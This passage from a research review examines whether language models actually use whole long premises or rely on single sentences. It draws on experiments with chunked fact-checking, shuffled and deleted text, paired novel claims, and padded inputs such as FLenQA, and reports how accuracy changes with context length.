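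For much longer documents, the evidence is more indirect. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) retrieved the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, then included up to two neighboring sentences on either side. On summaries of European court judgments, the neighbors raised AlignScore's average score from 0.36 to 0.64 and MiniCheck's from 0.47 to 0.60. The simple version of SummaC rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. This is expected because SummaC splits the added text into sentences again, so a neighbor raises the score only if it supports the claim better on its own than the retrieved sentences do.

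The higher scores suggest that context helps, but Mujahid and colleagues had no human judgments of these summaries. False claims might also have scored higher with more text.

Recent systems are designed to keep the advantages of short units while combining some information across them. *SEEK* (2026) notes that short units contain less irrelevant text but can separate a statement from its context. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) introduces an encoder that reads a document in chunks and merges the chunks' internal representations, which preserve more information than a single score per chunk.

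Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, instead compare each claim with the document cut into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, 31 in all. They subtract the highest contradiction score from the highest entailment score. The largest piece is the whole document, so two distant facts can at least appear in the same input if the document fits within the encoder's input limit. The smallest pieces grow with the document, and in an average ContractNLI contract each would hold about five spans. Their system beat others that need similarly little compute on three of four benchmarks, but they did not test it against SummaC.

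*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim first against overlapping chunks of the text and then against the full text. The paper illustrates the need for the second step with a subscription policy and the claim that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days. One sentence of the policy limits extensions to the free trial, the next limits them to new users with verified identity, and the fourth sets the length at seven days. The whole policy supports the claim, but no two-sentence chunk does.

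On one benchmark of answers generated from retrieved documents, the second step raised F1 for detecting unsupported answers from 74.0 to 77.6. On another, F1 stayed at 84.5. Yu and colleagues suggest that the step helps where evidence is spread over several chunks. Precision fell slightly on both benchmarks and recall rose, so the full text must have led the system to reject more answers, probably because support that had looked sufficient within one chunk no longer did in context. If the step had mainly found scattered support that the first step missed, it should have reduced false alarms and so raised precision.

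Their tests of chunk size are also consistent with the false-alarm problem in retrieve-and-predict. In their first step, a contradiction in any chunk overrides support found elsewhere. With 15-sentence chunks, precision fell from 67.9% to 63.6% when the overlap increased from 5 to 10 sentences. The larger overlap should have made it easier to find evidence that spans a boundary, but it also created more chunks. With chunks of 25 sentences or more, precision was about 77% whatever the overlap.

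## Direct tests of whether a model uses the whole passage

A model given a whole document might still rely on one sentence, and its accuracy on intact documents cannot show whether it does. Researchers can learn more by changing the text, asking the model about two nearly identical claims, or checking the reasons it gives. Most of these experiments use reading-comprehension questions or claims about novels, not the NLI datasets described so far.

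### One paragraph or one sentence at a time

HotpotQA is a collection of 113,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, most of them written to require information from two paragraphs. In the standard setting, a model receives both paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones that share words with the question. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in Congo protects. One paragraph identifies the animal as the bonobo, and another gives its former name, pygmy chimpanzee.

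Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested how well a model could answer questions without connecting paragraphs. Their version of BERT read each of the ten paragraphs separately and produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The system returned the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score.

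Its F1, which measures the overlap in words between the given answer and the correct one, was 67.1. The best system in the comparison reached 69.8. The bonobo question shows how this is possible. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a model that looks for an animal's former name can ignore the reserve.

People could often answer without the second paragraph too. On 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared person, place or thing, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs, and another group who saw only one of the two needed paragraphs scored 82.1. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 such questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 could be answered from one paragraph because the irrelevant paragraphs offered no plausible alternative, 26 contained more information than a reader needed, and 8 asked for a single fact.

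In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested a model that scored each sentence separately and chose the one most likely to contain the answer. It was right for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. They note that this figure may overstate what such a model can do, because some sentences contain several plausible answers.

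These results show that many HotpotQA questions do not require combining paragraphs, but a model that receives all ten may combine them anyway. Chen and Durrett suspect that a model with access to the full text was also just reasoning over single sentences, because it scored lower than their sentence-by-sentence model. But the full-text model's score is an F1 of 56.5 for giving the answer, while the sentence-by-sentence model's is an accuracy of 57.2% for finding the sentence that contains it, which is an easier task.

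They also found that a model needs less of the input to score well when it can choose from a list of answers. In a version of HotpotQA with ten options per question, a model that saw only the question and the options scored 68.0%, and one that also read the paragraphs scored 70.0%. NLI has only two or three possible answers, so a good score on part of a premise means little unless it is well above the hypothesis-only baseline.

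### Shuffled and deleted text

In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019) altered the texts of ten datasets in twelve ways. They fine-tuned BERT-large on the original texts and tested it on the altered ones. They reason that if the model still answers a question correctly, the question does not require whatever the alteration removed.

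The reading tests that Mishra and colleagues converted into NLI include two of the datasets, RACE and MultiRC. The table shows BERT's accuracy on both. Random guessing would give 25% on RACE and 50% on MultiRC.

| What BERT received | RACE | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 68.8% | 78.0% |
| Sentences in random order | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| Words in random order within each sentence | 59.7% | 71.4% |
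| Only the sentences most similar to the question | 52.1% | 67.9% |
| All words in random order | 51.7% | 64.3% |
| No passage | 41.0% | 61.7% |

Across the ten datasets, BERT kept 95.4% of its original score when the sentences were shuffled and 78.5% when the words within each sentence were shuffled. Sugawara and colleagues conclude that most questions BERT answers correctly may not require grammar or complex reasoning. The percentages overstate how much BERT gets from the scrambled passages, since it could answer many of the questions without any passage. On RACE, the passage raises BERT's score by 28 points, and a passage with scrambled sentences still raises it by 19, about two thirds as much.

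The result for sentence order is weak evidence about whether BERT combines sentences. A reader needs both "The vaccine is in Room 4" and "Room 4 is a freezer" to conclude that the vaccine is in a freezer, but the order of the two sentences doesn't matter.

A closer test of sentence matching is to keep only the sentences most similar to the question. With these sentences alone, BERT gains 11 of the 28 points that it gains from the full passage on RACE, and 6 of 16 on MultiRC. It therefore seems to get most of its benefit from the rest of the passage. This is evidence against the simplest form of the shortcut, in which a model reads only the sentence that shares the most words with the question.

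A model whose score drops sharply on partial input may still rely on a single sentence, because the researchers may have kept the wrong part of the passage. On HotpotQA, keeping only the sentences most similar to the question cut BERT's F1 from 63.6 to 16.9, yet a model that learned which single paragraph to answer from reached 67.1. The sentence that shares the most words with a HotpotQA question probably often describes the entity linking the question to the answer, rather than the answer itself.

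#### Why the scores can mislead

BERT had never trained on scrambled text, so unfamiliarity may explain part of any drop. When Sugawara and colleagues also trained BERT on passages with scrambled sentences, its F1 on HotpotQA rose from 43.1 to 66.8, slightly above its score on intact text. Averaged over all datasets, its score rose from 78.5% to 91.8% of the original. They did not retrain BERT on passages reduced to the most similar sentences, so unfamiliarity may also explain part of the 17-point drop on RACE.

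Min and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced HotpotQA's irrelevant paragraphs with ones that their single-paragraph model wrongly took to contain the answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but training on similar paragraphs raised it to 60.1. Without the retraining, many more questions would have seemed to require two paragraphs than actually do.

High scores are also hard to interpret. Sugawara and colleagues took 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly and shuffled all the words in the passages. People could find a reasonable basis for answering 30% of the questions, while BERT still got 75% right. One passage describes a teacher who starts class by calling up each student for admiration and a high-five, and the correct option is that he praises his students one by one. BERT chose that option from the shuffled words, perhaps because of cues in the options.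 It may still have used word order when the passages were intact, since a model can do well on partial input and also use the additional information in the full input.

### One excerpt or twenty

In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested a newer model, GPT-4o, on the same questions with different amounts of text. They searched novels for the 20 excerpts most relevant to each question and its correct answer, then gave GPT-4o all 20, only the one it had picked as the best, or no text. They used about 100 questions from each dataset.

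| Questions | Random guessing | No text | Best excerpt | 20 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞Bench (multiple choice) | 25.0% | 77.0% | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| DetectiveQA | 25.0% | 50.5% | 55.2% | 73.3% |
| NoCha, public part | 50.0% | 80.2% | 57.4% | 73.8% |
| PRELUDE | 50.0% | 56.0% | 53.0% | 59.0% |

On ∞Bench, GPT-4o did nearly as well with one excerpt as with 20. Adding the other 19 raised its score by 18 points on DetectiveQA and 16 on NoCha, so it evidently used more than one excerpt there, unless it often picked the wrong one as the best. The six-point gain on PRELUDE could be chance.

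GPT-4o did best on the public part of NoCha when it received no text. The claims in that part are about classic novels, which the model had probably memorized in training. A test of whether a model uses a passage therefore needs passages the model has not memorized.

### Pairs of nearly identical claims

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, built the full version of NoCha by asking people to write claims about novels they had read, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024. The 67 books average 98,500 words. Each of the 1,001 pairs has a true claim and a false one about the same event or character. A model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, much like NLI with two labels. It gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

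In one pair of claims on NoCha's website, the true claim is that a character named Nusis cannot work out what kind of portal is opened by a key found in a wooden chest. The false claim is that she can. She fails because the "key" is actually the cure for a poison. One model rejected the true claim on the mistaken grounds that the key had not been in the chest, but did not dispute that detail when it judged the false claim. It answered "false" both times, which would have earned half the credit if each claim were scored separately.

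GPT-4o did best, with 55.8% of pairs correct, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4%. All the models with downloadable weights scored below 25%. People who had read the books judged 148 of 152 claims correctly. Even if each of their four errors was in a different pair, they got about 95% of pairs right.

GPT-4o judged 77.5% of the true claims and 75.9% of the false ones correctly. From these figures, readers can work out what it did with its 617 pairs:

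- It labeled both claims correctly in 344 pairs.
- It called both claims true in 134 pairs and both false in 124.
- It got both wrong in only 15 pairs.

GPT-4o usually failed by giving both claims the same label. A model that matched single sentences would do this whenever no single sentence distinguished the two claims, but a model that never found the relevant part of the book would do it too.

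#### Claims that need one sentence and claims that need the whole book

For 121 of the pairs, annotators recorded how much of the book a reader needs to judge the claims. The table shows the closed models' combined accuracy on full books and GPT-4o's accuracy with only 5, 25 or 50 excerpts of about 285 words each, retrieved by keyword search.

| Evidence needed | Pairs | Closed models, full book | GPT-4o, 5 excerpts | GPT-4o, 25 excerpts | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
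|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 15 | 59.8% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| A longer passage | 48 | 47.6% | 22.9% | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 58 | 41.6% | 25.9% | 29.3% | 41.4% |

The models scored 18 points lower on claims that required the whole book, as one would expect if they relied on single sentences. The size of the difference is uncertain because the first row has only 15 pairs. The models also failed on 40% of the pairs that one or two sentences could settle, so much of their difficulty did not come from combining distant parts of a book.

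The models scored 41.6% on whole-book claims, which also doesn't fit a model that uses only one sentence. If no single sentence distinguishes the two claims, such a model should do no better than guessing, unless the wording of the claims reveals the answer. GPT-4o scored at the level of guessing with five excerpts and well above it with 50, which suggests that it used several of them.

Karpinska and colleagues also tested claims about individual stories in four short-story collections. Models received either the relevant story or the entire collection. Claude 3 Opus lost up to 44.5 points when it received the entire collection, while two Gemini models lost little. The evidence was the same in both conditions, so the need to combine sentences cannot explain the loss.

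#### Later scores

*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports the most recent leading score on the full set of pairs, 67.4% for OpenAI's o1-preview. Current models are much stronger, so this score is a poor guide to how they would do. Other long-context tasks provide some evidence. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, a 2026 benchmark study, models including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on several basic versions of the tasks, but their scores dropped sharply as the tasks became harder.

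Pham and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to small models. They had language models write pairs of claims from chapter outlines and summaries of older novels, then fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 16,000 of these claims. Its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 76.0% on new pairs of the same kind, but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha. They think the gain on NoCha was smaller because its claims often depend on details that an outline leaves out. Scoring claims in pairs makes guessing less likely to succeed, but does not ensure that judging them requires the whole book.

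Paired scores can also be too high if a system knows which claims belong together. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system that checks scientific claims against tables and figures. Individually, GPT-5.5 got 69.9% of pairs right and Claude Fable 5 got 74.4%. A combination of three models scored 72.2% without using the pairing and 93.5% with it. A system that knows exactly one claim in each pair is true only has to choose the more plausible one, which raises the score for random guessing from 25% to 50%. Such a system also can't give both claims the same label, which was GPT-4o's most common failure on NoCha.

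### Checking the reasons

A model can label both claims correctly through faulty reasoning. Three of the NoCha researchers read the models' explanations for claims about seven books they knew. When the label was correct, the explanation still contained an error 16.9% of the time for Claude 3 Opus, 21.7% for GPT-4o and 65.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Some of these errors matter more than others. One false claim calls Owen the cousin of Trey, but he is the cousin of the heroine, Sonya. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered "false", but its explanation treated the mistaken family tie as correct and gave another part of the claim as the reason. In another case, Claude 3 Opus correctly answered "true" to the claim that two characters had the same dream, and it quoted the line that proves it. Its explanation was wrong only about who had rescued them from the water. Counting both explanations as wrong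 treats the first answer, which was lucky, the same as the second, which rests on the right evidence.

Yu and colleagues made the reasons a main part of their evaluation. Their benchmark, PRELUDE, consists of 795 invented backstories for characters in 13 books, and a model must decide whether each is consistent with the book. One backstory says that Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, studied an Indian medical text in Goa and became an expert on poisons. This contradicts the novel, where Faria never shows this expertise. No sentence states that he lacks it, so a reader has to consider everything Faria does.

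The researchers say that 88% of the backstories require evidence from several parts of the book. That figure appears to count every backstory except those that contradict one specific detail. If so, it includes 164 backstories that are consistent with the book but barely related to its plot. For these, a reader has to search the whole book to rule out a contradiction, but may not have to combine evidence from different parts of it.

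People and models were tested on 100 of the backstories, and the reasons were checked by hand for validity. In the table, "excerpts" means 40 passages of 500 tokens each, found by a search. Most of the models' answer scores are averages over three runs, while the check of the reasons used the best run.

| | Source of information | Correct answer | Correct answer with valid reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
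| People | book | 82% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | memory | 68.7% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | memory | 65.0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | excerpts | 66.0% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | excerpts | 66.3% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | excerpts | 64.0% | 45% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | web search | 63% | 51% |

The models' two scores differ by 12 to 26 points. Guessing alone would produce a gap of that size, so the gap does not necessarily show that they used a shortcut. If a model had valid reasons for 47% of its answers and flipped a coin for the rest, it would get about 73% right. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than that. Comparing the models' 43 to 51% with people's 79% is more informative.

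The table also includes no model that received a whole book as input. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest answer score, received none of the text. These results show that the models often reasoned badly about the stories, but they don't show whether a model given the full novel would rely on isolated sentences.

#### The peak at 20,000 tokens

Yu and colleagues also varied how much text the search supplied to GPT-4o. The model performed best with around 20,000 tokens, about 5% of an average book in the collection. They explain that shorter selections often miss important evidence, while longer ones overwhelm the model.

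But the search adds the most relevant excerpts first, so the text beyond 20,000 tokens is also less relevant than the text before it. The peak therefore depends on search quality as well as the amount of text, and it may occur at a different length with another search method or model. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points between lengths could also be due to chance.

The order of the excerpts made little difference. On the full dataset, GPT-4o's F1 was 62.9 with the most relevant excerpts first and 60.1 with the excerpts in the order of the book, which is closer to how a person would read the story.

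#### What an explanation can show

A written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model could choose "contradict" because the backstory sounds unlikely and then find a valid objection to it. It could also use the right passages and misreport one of them. An error in an explanation shows that the model got something wrong about the text, but not which sentences affected the answer. To find that out, researchers have to change sentences in the passage and see whether the answer changes.

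### The missing test for long NLI premises

The DocNLI experiments with shortened premises and randomly selected sentences were partial-input tests. Like the HotpotQA results, they cannot show how a model uses a premise when the hypothesis depends on two distant sentences.

A direct test would start with pairs that a model labels correctly, remove one of the two needed sentences, and check whether the label changes. The experiments described so far on ConTRoL, DocNLI, LawngNLI and ContractNLI do not include this test, and its absence is the main gap in the evidence for sentence-level shortcuts. Min and colleagues ran a similar test by withholding a needed paragraph, but they tested people rather than models.

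ContractNLI would suit this deletion test because annotators have already marked the evidence. For example, researchers could delete the definition from the contract that defines "Representatives" to include professional advisors. For the hypothesis that the recipient may share information with such advisors, the correct label should then change from entailment to neutral. A model that still answers entailment did not need the definition, although it may have relied on general knowledge of contracts instead of the other clause. Removing an irrelevant clause of similar length would show how often the model's answer changes merely because the text is different. Some of the marked evidence repeats other evidence, so people would first have to confirm that the shortened contract no longer supports the hypothesis.

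## Large language models when only the length changes

A padding test adds irrelevant text to a passage without changing the evidence or the question, whereas a deletion test removes evidence. If a model's accuracy falls after padding, the added text must be the cause, because answering still requires the same sentences and the same inference. The comparisons by length on ConTRoL and DocNLI did not hold the questions fixed.

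In one padding item, a text states that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker. The question is whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton, and the answer is "true". As with the freezer documents, neither statement is enough on its own. The task resembles NLI with two labels. In the short version, each statement opens a paragraph that elaborates on it without adding information, and these two paragraphs are the whole text, about 250 tokens long. In the long version, the same paragraphs are placed at separate points in an excerpt from an unrelated novel, which brings the text to 3,000 tokens.

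### FLenQA: 250 to 3,000 tokens

The item comes from FLenQA, a dataset that Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg introduced in *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024). It has 100 items for each of three tasks:

- **Comparisons:** two statements about age, size or the like, as above.
- **People in rooms:** one statement places a person in a named room, another gives the room a property such as a marble floor, and the question is whether the person is in a room with that property.
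- **Rules:** the text gives two facts and a rule, and the question is whether a statement follows.

Levy and colleagues lengthened every item to 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. Averaged over GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mistral Medium and Mixtral 8x7B, accuracy fell from 92% to 68% at 3,000 tokens, or about 2,300 words. True and false answers are equally common, so guessing gives 50%, and the models lost more than half of their advantage over guessing. All five accept far longer inputs, so truncation did not cause the drop.

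Accuracy fell when the text exceeded 500 tokens, whether the two paragraphs containing the evidence were together at the start, in the middle or at the end. Most models did even worse when the paragraphs were apart.

For most models, padding from a novel lowered accuracy more than paragraphs from other items of the same task. The researchers had expected the novel to be easier to ignore. The paragraphs from other items never mentioned the people in the question, so a model could rule them out by name. In another version, the padding was only copies of the two key paragraphs. All five models still lost accuracy as the text grew, even though they had nothing irrelevant to ignore and no need to search. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less than they did with irrelevant text.

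As inputs grew longer, some models more often replied that the text did not contain enough information, which Levy and colleagues counted as wrong. In three-label NLI, that reply would be "neutral", so long premises can produce false neutral answers even without truncation.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised accuracy for most of them, but the benefit grew with length only for GPT-4. The models left out key sentences from their written reasoning more often when the text was longer, and answers with such an omission had about three times the odds of being wrong. So part of the drop in accuracy on longer texts probably came from failing to find the evidence.

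Newer reasoning models hardly show the drop. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives scores on FLenQA's 3,000-token items. Phi-4, a conventional model, scored 82.0% and GPT-4o 90.8%, while three reasoning models (two versions of Phi-4-reasoning and OpenAI's o3-mini) scored between 96.8% and 97.9%. Length can have lowered those three scores by at most about three points, and the position of the evidence did not affect them. Phi-4-reasoning is Phi-4 with further training in reasoning, so removing the drop did not require a larger model.

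### When the model can recite the evidence

A model that fails on a padded text may have missed the evidence, or it may have found the evidence and failed to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, set out to separate the two. They put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, with the padding in between, and used four tasks that models do well on when the input is short:

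- adding three out of 50 listed numbers
- GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, with worked steps included in the evidence
- MMLU, a multiple-choice exam
- HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs

In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to copy the evidence and the question word for word and counted any difference as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays in the input, Llama-3.1-8B copied 97% of the MMLU items perfectly, the same share as without the essays, but its accuracy on those items fell from 63% to 39%.

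In one of their examples of such a failure, the model had to find x3, given that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 + 46. It first answered 146. After the researchers inserted 25,000 blank spaces before the question, it repeated all the conditions correctly and worked out that x2 is 100, but then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not answer.

Essays can distract a model even when it can recite the evidence, so the researchers removed the distraction in stages. They replaced the essays with blank spaces, then moved the spaces in front of the evidence so that the evidence was right next to the question. Finally, they masked the padding so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with each kind of padding at 30,000 tokens. The last column shows the change in perfect recitation with essays.

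| Model and task | Accuracy without padding | Essays | Spaces | Spaces before the evidence | Masked padding | Recitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 | −17.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 | −10.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 | −10.8 |
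| Mistral, sums | 68.0% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 | −1.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 | −10.7 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 | −28.9 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 | +9.5 |

"Perfect retrieval" in the paper's title overstates the recitation results, since recitation fell by at least 10 points in five of the eight rows. The clearest cases are Llama on MMLU and Mistral on sums, where accuracy dropped by 24 and 66 points although recitation hardly changed. Even in these cases, a model that can recite the evidence when told to may not retrieve it when asked only for an answer.

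When the added text is masked, the model can attend only to the words of the short version and has nothing to search through. Accuracy still fell by 8 to 50 points, so failure to find the evidence cannot fully explain the drop.

Even with masking, the question comes 30,000 positions after the evidence. In most rows, the drop was much smaller when the evidence was next to the question, so much of the effect the researchers attribute to length seems to come from distance. They connect the drop to earlier work on positions that models rarely saw in training.

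*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) rejects masking as a way to measure the effect of length. The table partly supports this objection. Masking removes more distraction than spaces do, yet it hurt performance more in five of the eight rows, perhaps because a long empty gap is unlike any text the models had trained on.

The same paper reports its own test of five small open models, which had to look up a value in texts of 512 to 32,000 tokens. With neutral padding, four of the five stayed between 97% and 100% accurate up to 4,000 tokens, and one of them did so up to 32,000. Accuracy fell when the added text consisted of statements in the same format as the evidence. But looking up a value is closer to Du and colleagues' recitation test, where accuracy also held up fairly well, than to the problems their models had to solve. The two results are compatible if padding interferes less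 with finding a fact than with reasoning from it.

#### Larger models, and a remedy

Llama and Mistral are small models, with seven to eight billion parameters. Du and colleagues also gave three larger models 30,000 tokens of blank spaces, but did not test recitation. GPT-4o lost seven points on GSM8K, three on HumanEval, one on MMLU and none on sums. Gemini 2.0 gained six points on GSM8K and lost at most four on any other task.

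Claude Sonnet's accuracy on MMLU dropped from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to answer in the required form. Its results on sums and HumanEval are identical at every length, probably because of a copying error in the paper.

As a remedy, the researchers had the model copy out the relevant evidence and then answer from a new, short prompt containing only the copy and the question. On GSM8K problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method also added about six points when there was no padding, so that much of the 31-point gain is not due to the shorter input. GPT-4o gained up to four points on a test with questions about several documents. Like the keyword search in LawngNLI, the method works only if it picks out the right passages.

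### Padding that resembles the evidence

Padding tests use inputs unlike real documents, such as a passage with 30,000 blank spaces added or a few relevant contract clauses inserted into a novel. Critics can argue that the tests understate the difficulty of long documents because the padding may be too easy to recognize, or that they overstate it because the padding may be too strange.

Sileo (2025), in *Logic Haystacks*, argues that ordinary padding is too easy. The test uses premises of 8 to 2,048 short sentences in simplified English. In a three-sentence example, the premise is that everyone who is happy is rich, that Mary is happy and that Nina is rich. The hypothesis, that Mary is not rich, contradicts the first two sentences together, and the model has to name those two sentences.

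An automated theorem prover checked that the premise did not contradict itself. It also confirmed that removing any one evidence sentence made the contradiction with the hypothesis disappear, so every evidence sentence is necessary. Sileo made the shorter versions by randomly dropping irrelevant sentences from the full premise, so the evidence is the same at every length.

The test covered GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and three sizes of Llama 3.1, all of which could find a single planted fact almost perfectly in at least 32,000 tokens of text. When the contradiction involved two sentences, none scored above 20% with 1,024 sentences, or roughly 12,500 tokens. Performance was already breaking down at 128 sentences, about 1,600 tokens. The models did considerably better when the padding was sentences from essays.

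Similar padding, however, makes the search harder as well as the text longer. A premise of 128 similar sentences contains 8,128 pairs that might jointly contradict the hypothesis, and one of 2,048 contains about 2.1 million, whereas essay sentences add no plausible candidates. The low scores therefore reflect both the harder search and the longer text. A real contract presents both difficulties too, because every clause is about the same agreement.

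#### Whole documents as padding

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, used real documents for both the evidence and the padding. Each of their 270 questions has its answer in one document, such as a report, a manual or a court filing. They added two or four other documents as padding. These were either on the same topic but without the answer, or chosen without regard to topic. With four added documents, the median input roughly tripled, from 116,000 characters to between 362,000 and 383,000.

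| | Source only | 2 random | 2 on topic | 4 random | 4 on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 72.6% | 73.3% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

Adding four random documents lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 3.7 points, or four to ten questions. Adding four documents on the same topic lowered it by about six points each for gpt-5-mini and grok-4.3 and by less than one for gemini-3.5-flash. Luo and colleagues ran each condition only once, and the documents on the same topic were slightly longer, so the difference between the two kinds of padding is only suggestive. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in *Logic Haystacks*. The sources were already long, so the experiment does not show what happens when a short text becomes a long one.

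#### When padding makes a question ambiguous

Dhara and Sheth (2026) found a much larger drop at a much shorter length. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, they gave GPT-4.1 a window of up to 256 tokens around the answer to each question, then added text from other questions until the input reached 2,048 tokens. Exact-match accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD, where one passage contains the answer, and from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA. They conclude that questions requiring several facts are especially vulnerable to irrelevant text.

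That may be true, but the drop could also come from how the researchers built the inputs. A window around the answer may leave out one of the two paragraphs that a HotpotQA question draws on. If the window for the question about the Congo reserve contains only the paragraph on the bonobo, a model can still answer, because no other animal appears. Once the researchers add paragraphs about other animals, the model can't tell which one is the answer. The first 256 added tokens accounted for 17 of the 27 points lost, which fits this explanation better than an effect of length.

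The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on what text researchers add. They can still use artificial padding to show that added text lowers a model's accuracy, since nothing else changes, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much accuracy a model will lose on a contract or a court opinion.

### Length and reasoning effort

Tests with realistic tasks avoid artificial padding but don't control for difficulty. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write the 500 texts and 1,899 tasks of CL-bench. The texts contain information that models are unlikely to have learned in training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone system. GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of tasks without the text, so the tasks test reading.

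Most of the ten models solved about 25 to 35% of the tasks with texts under 4,000 tokens and 5 to 10% of those with texts over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the long texts, with 16.2%, though all these absolute scores are out of date.

As on ConTRoL, the long texts come with different tasks, so the fall in scores does not measure the effect of length. For example, tasks that require working out a law from data have the longest texts on average and the lowest scores. Small differences also compound, as with DocNLI's long summaries, because an answer must meet every requirement on a checklist that averages 16.6 items. If a model's errors were independent, a drop from 93% to 85% in its chance of meeting each requirement would lower the share of solved tasks from 30% to 7%.

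Dou and colleagues also compared high and low settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. The setting often made little difference on texts under 4,000 tokens, but more of the models clearly benefited from the higher setting on longer texts.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) suggests a reason. Models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on the same mathematical problems when long irrelevant text came first. On problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level, the scores of four models, including Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Kimi K2 Thinking, fell by 9 to 15%. If long inputs make models reason less by default, a higher reasoning setting may partly compensate. That would also explain why reasoning models can handle FLenQA's easy, single-step items but still lose accuracy on hard problems.

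How much of a drop in accuracy researchers attribute to length can depend on whether they vary difficulty separately. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on logical proofs of different depths. In the original version, text length accounted for nearly all of the decline in a statistical model, with a coefficient of −1.48 against −0.15 for proof depth. The researchers then gave each problem a text of the same length at every depth. The coefficients became −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth, so both mattered to a similar degree.

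### A few thousand words and 100,000 tokens

A few thousand words of irrelevant text have only a small effect on recent models' overall scores on easy questions. The reasoning models on FLenQA lost at most about three points at 2,300 words. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) found no substantial change when filler more than doubled the length of each item in a batch, from 136 to 326 tokens.

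However, individual answers can change even when the overall score is stable. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added between 10 and 10,000 tokens of meaningless text to exam questions for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Some answers switched from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average. The instability generally increased with length, but by one measure GPT-5.5's instability had reached its maximum after only 100 tokens, so for that model the presence of irrelevant text evidently mattered more than the amount.

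*Beyond Context Length* (2026) estimates that, among natural long texts, moving from the shorter to the longer ones within a task lowers scores by only about one to two points. If a current model lost 25 points between premises of 500 and 3,000 words, as BART did on ConTRoL, length alone would therefore be an unlikely cause. The drop would more probably come from the questions, or from other parts of the premise that resemble the evidence.

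Around 100,000 tokens, the results vary much more with the task. Adding four documents brought Luo and colleagues' inputs to roughly 90,000 tokens and lowered scores by at most about six points. Other tests show steeper declines at shorter lengths, but they do not use the same questions at each length. In *General Decision Models* (2026), a model called Jev, which chooses from a limited set of outputs much as an NLI classifier does, scored 93.5% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% on texts of around 20,000.

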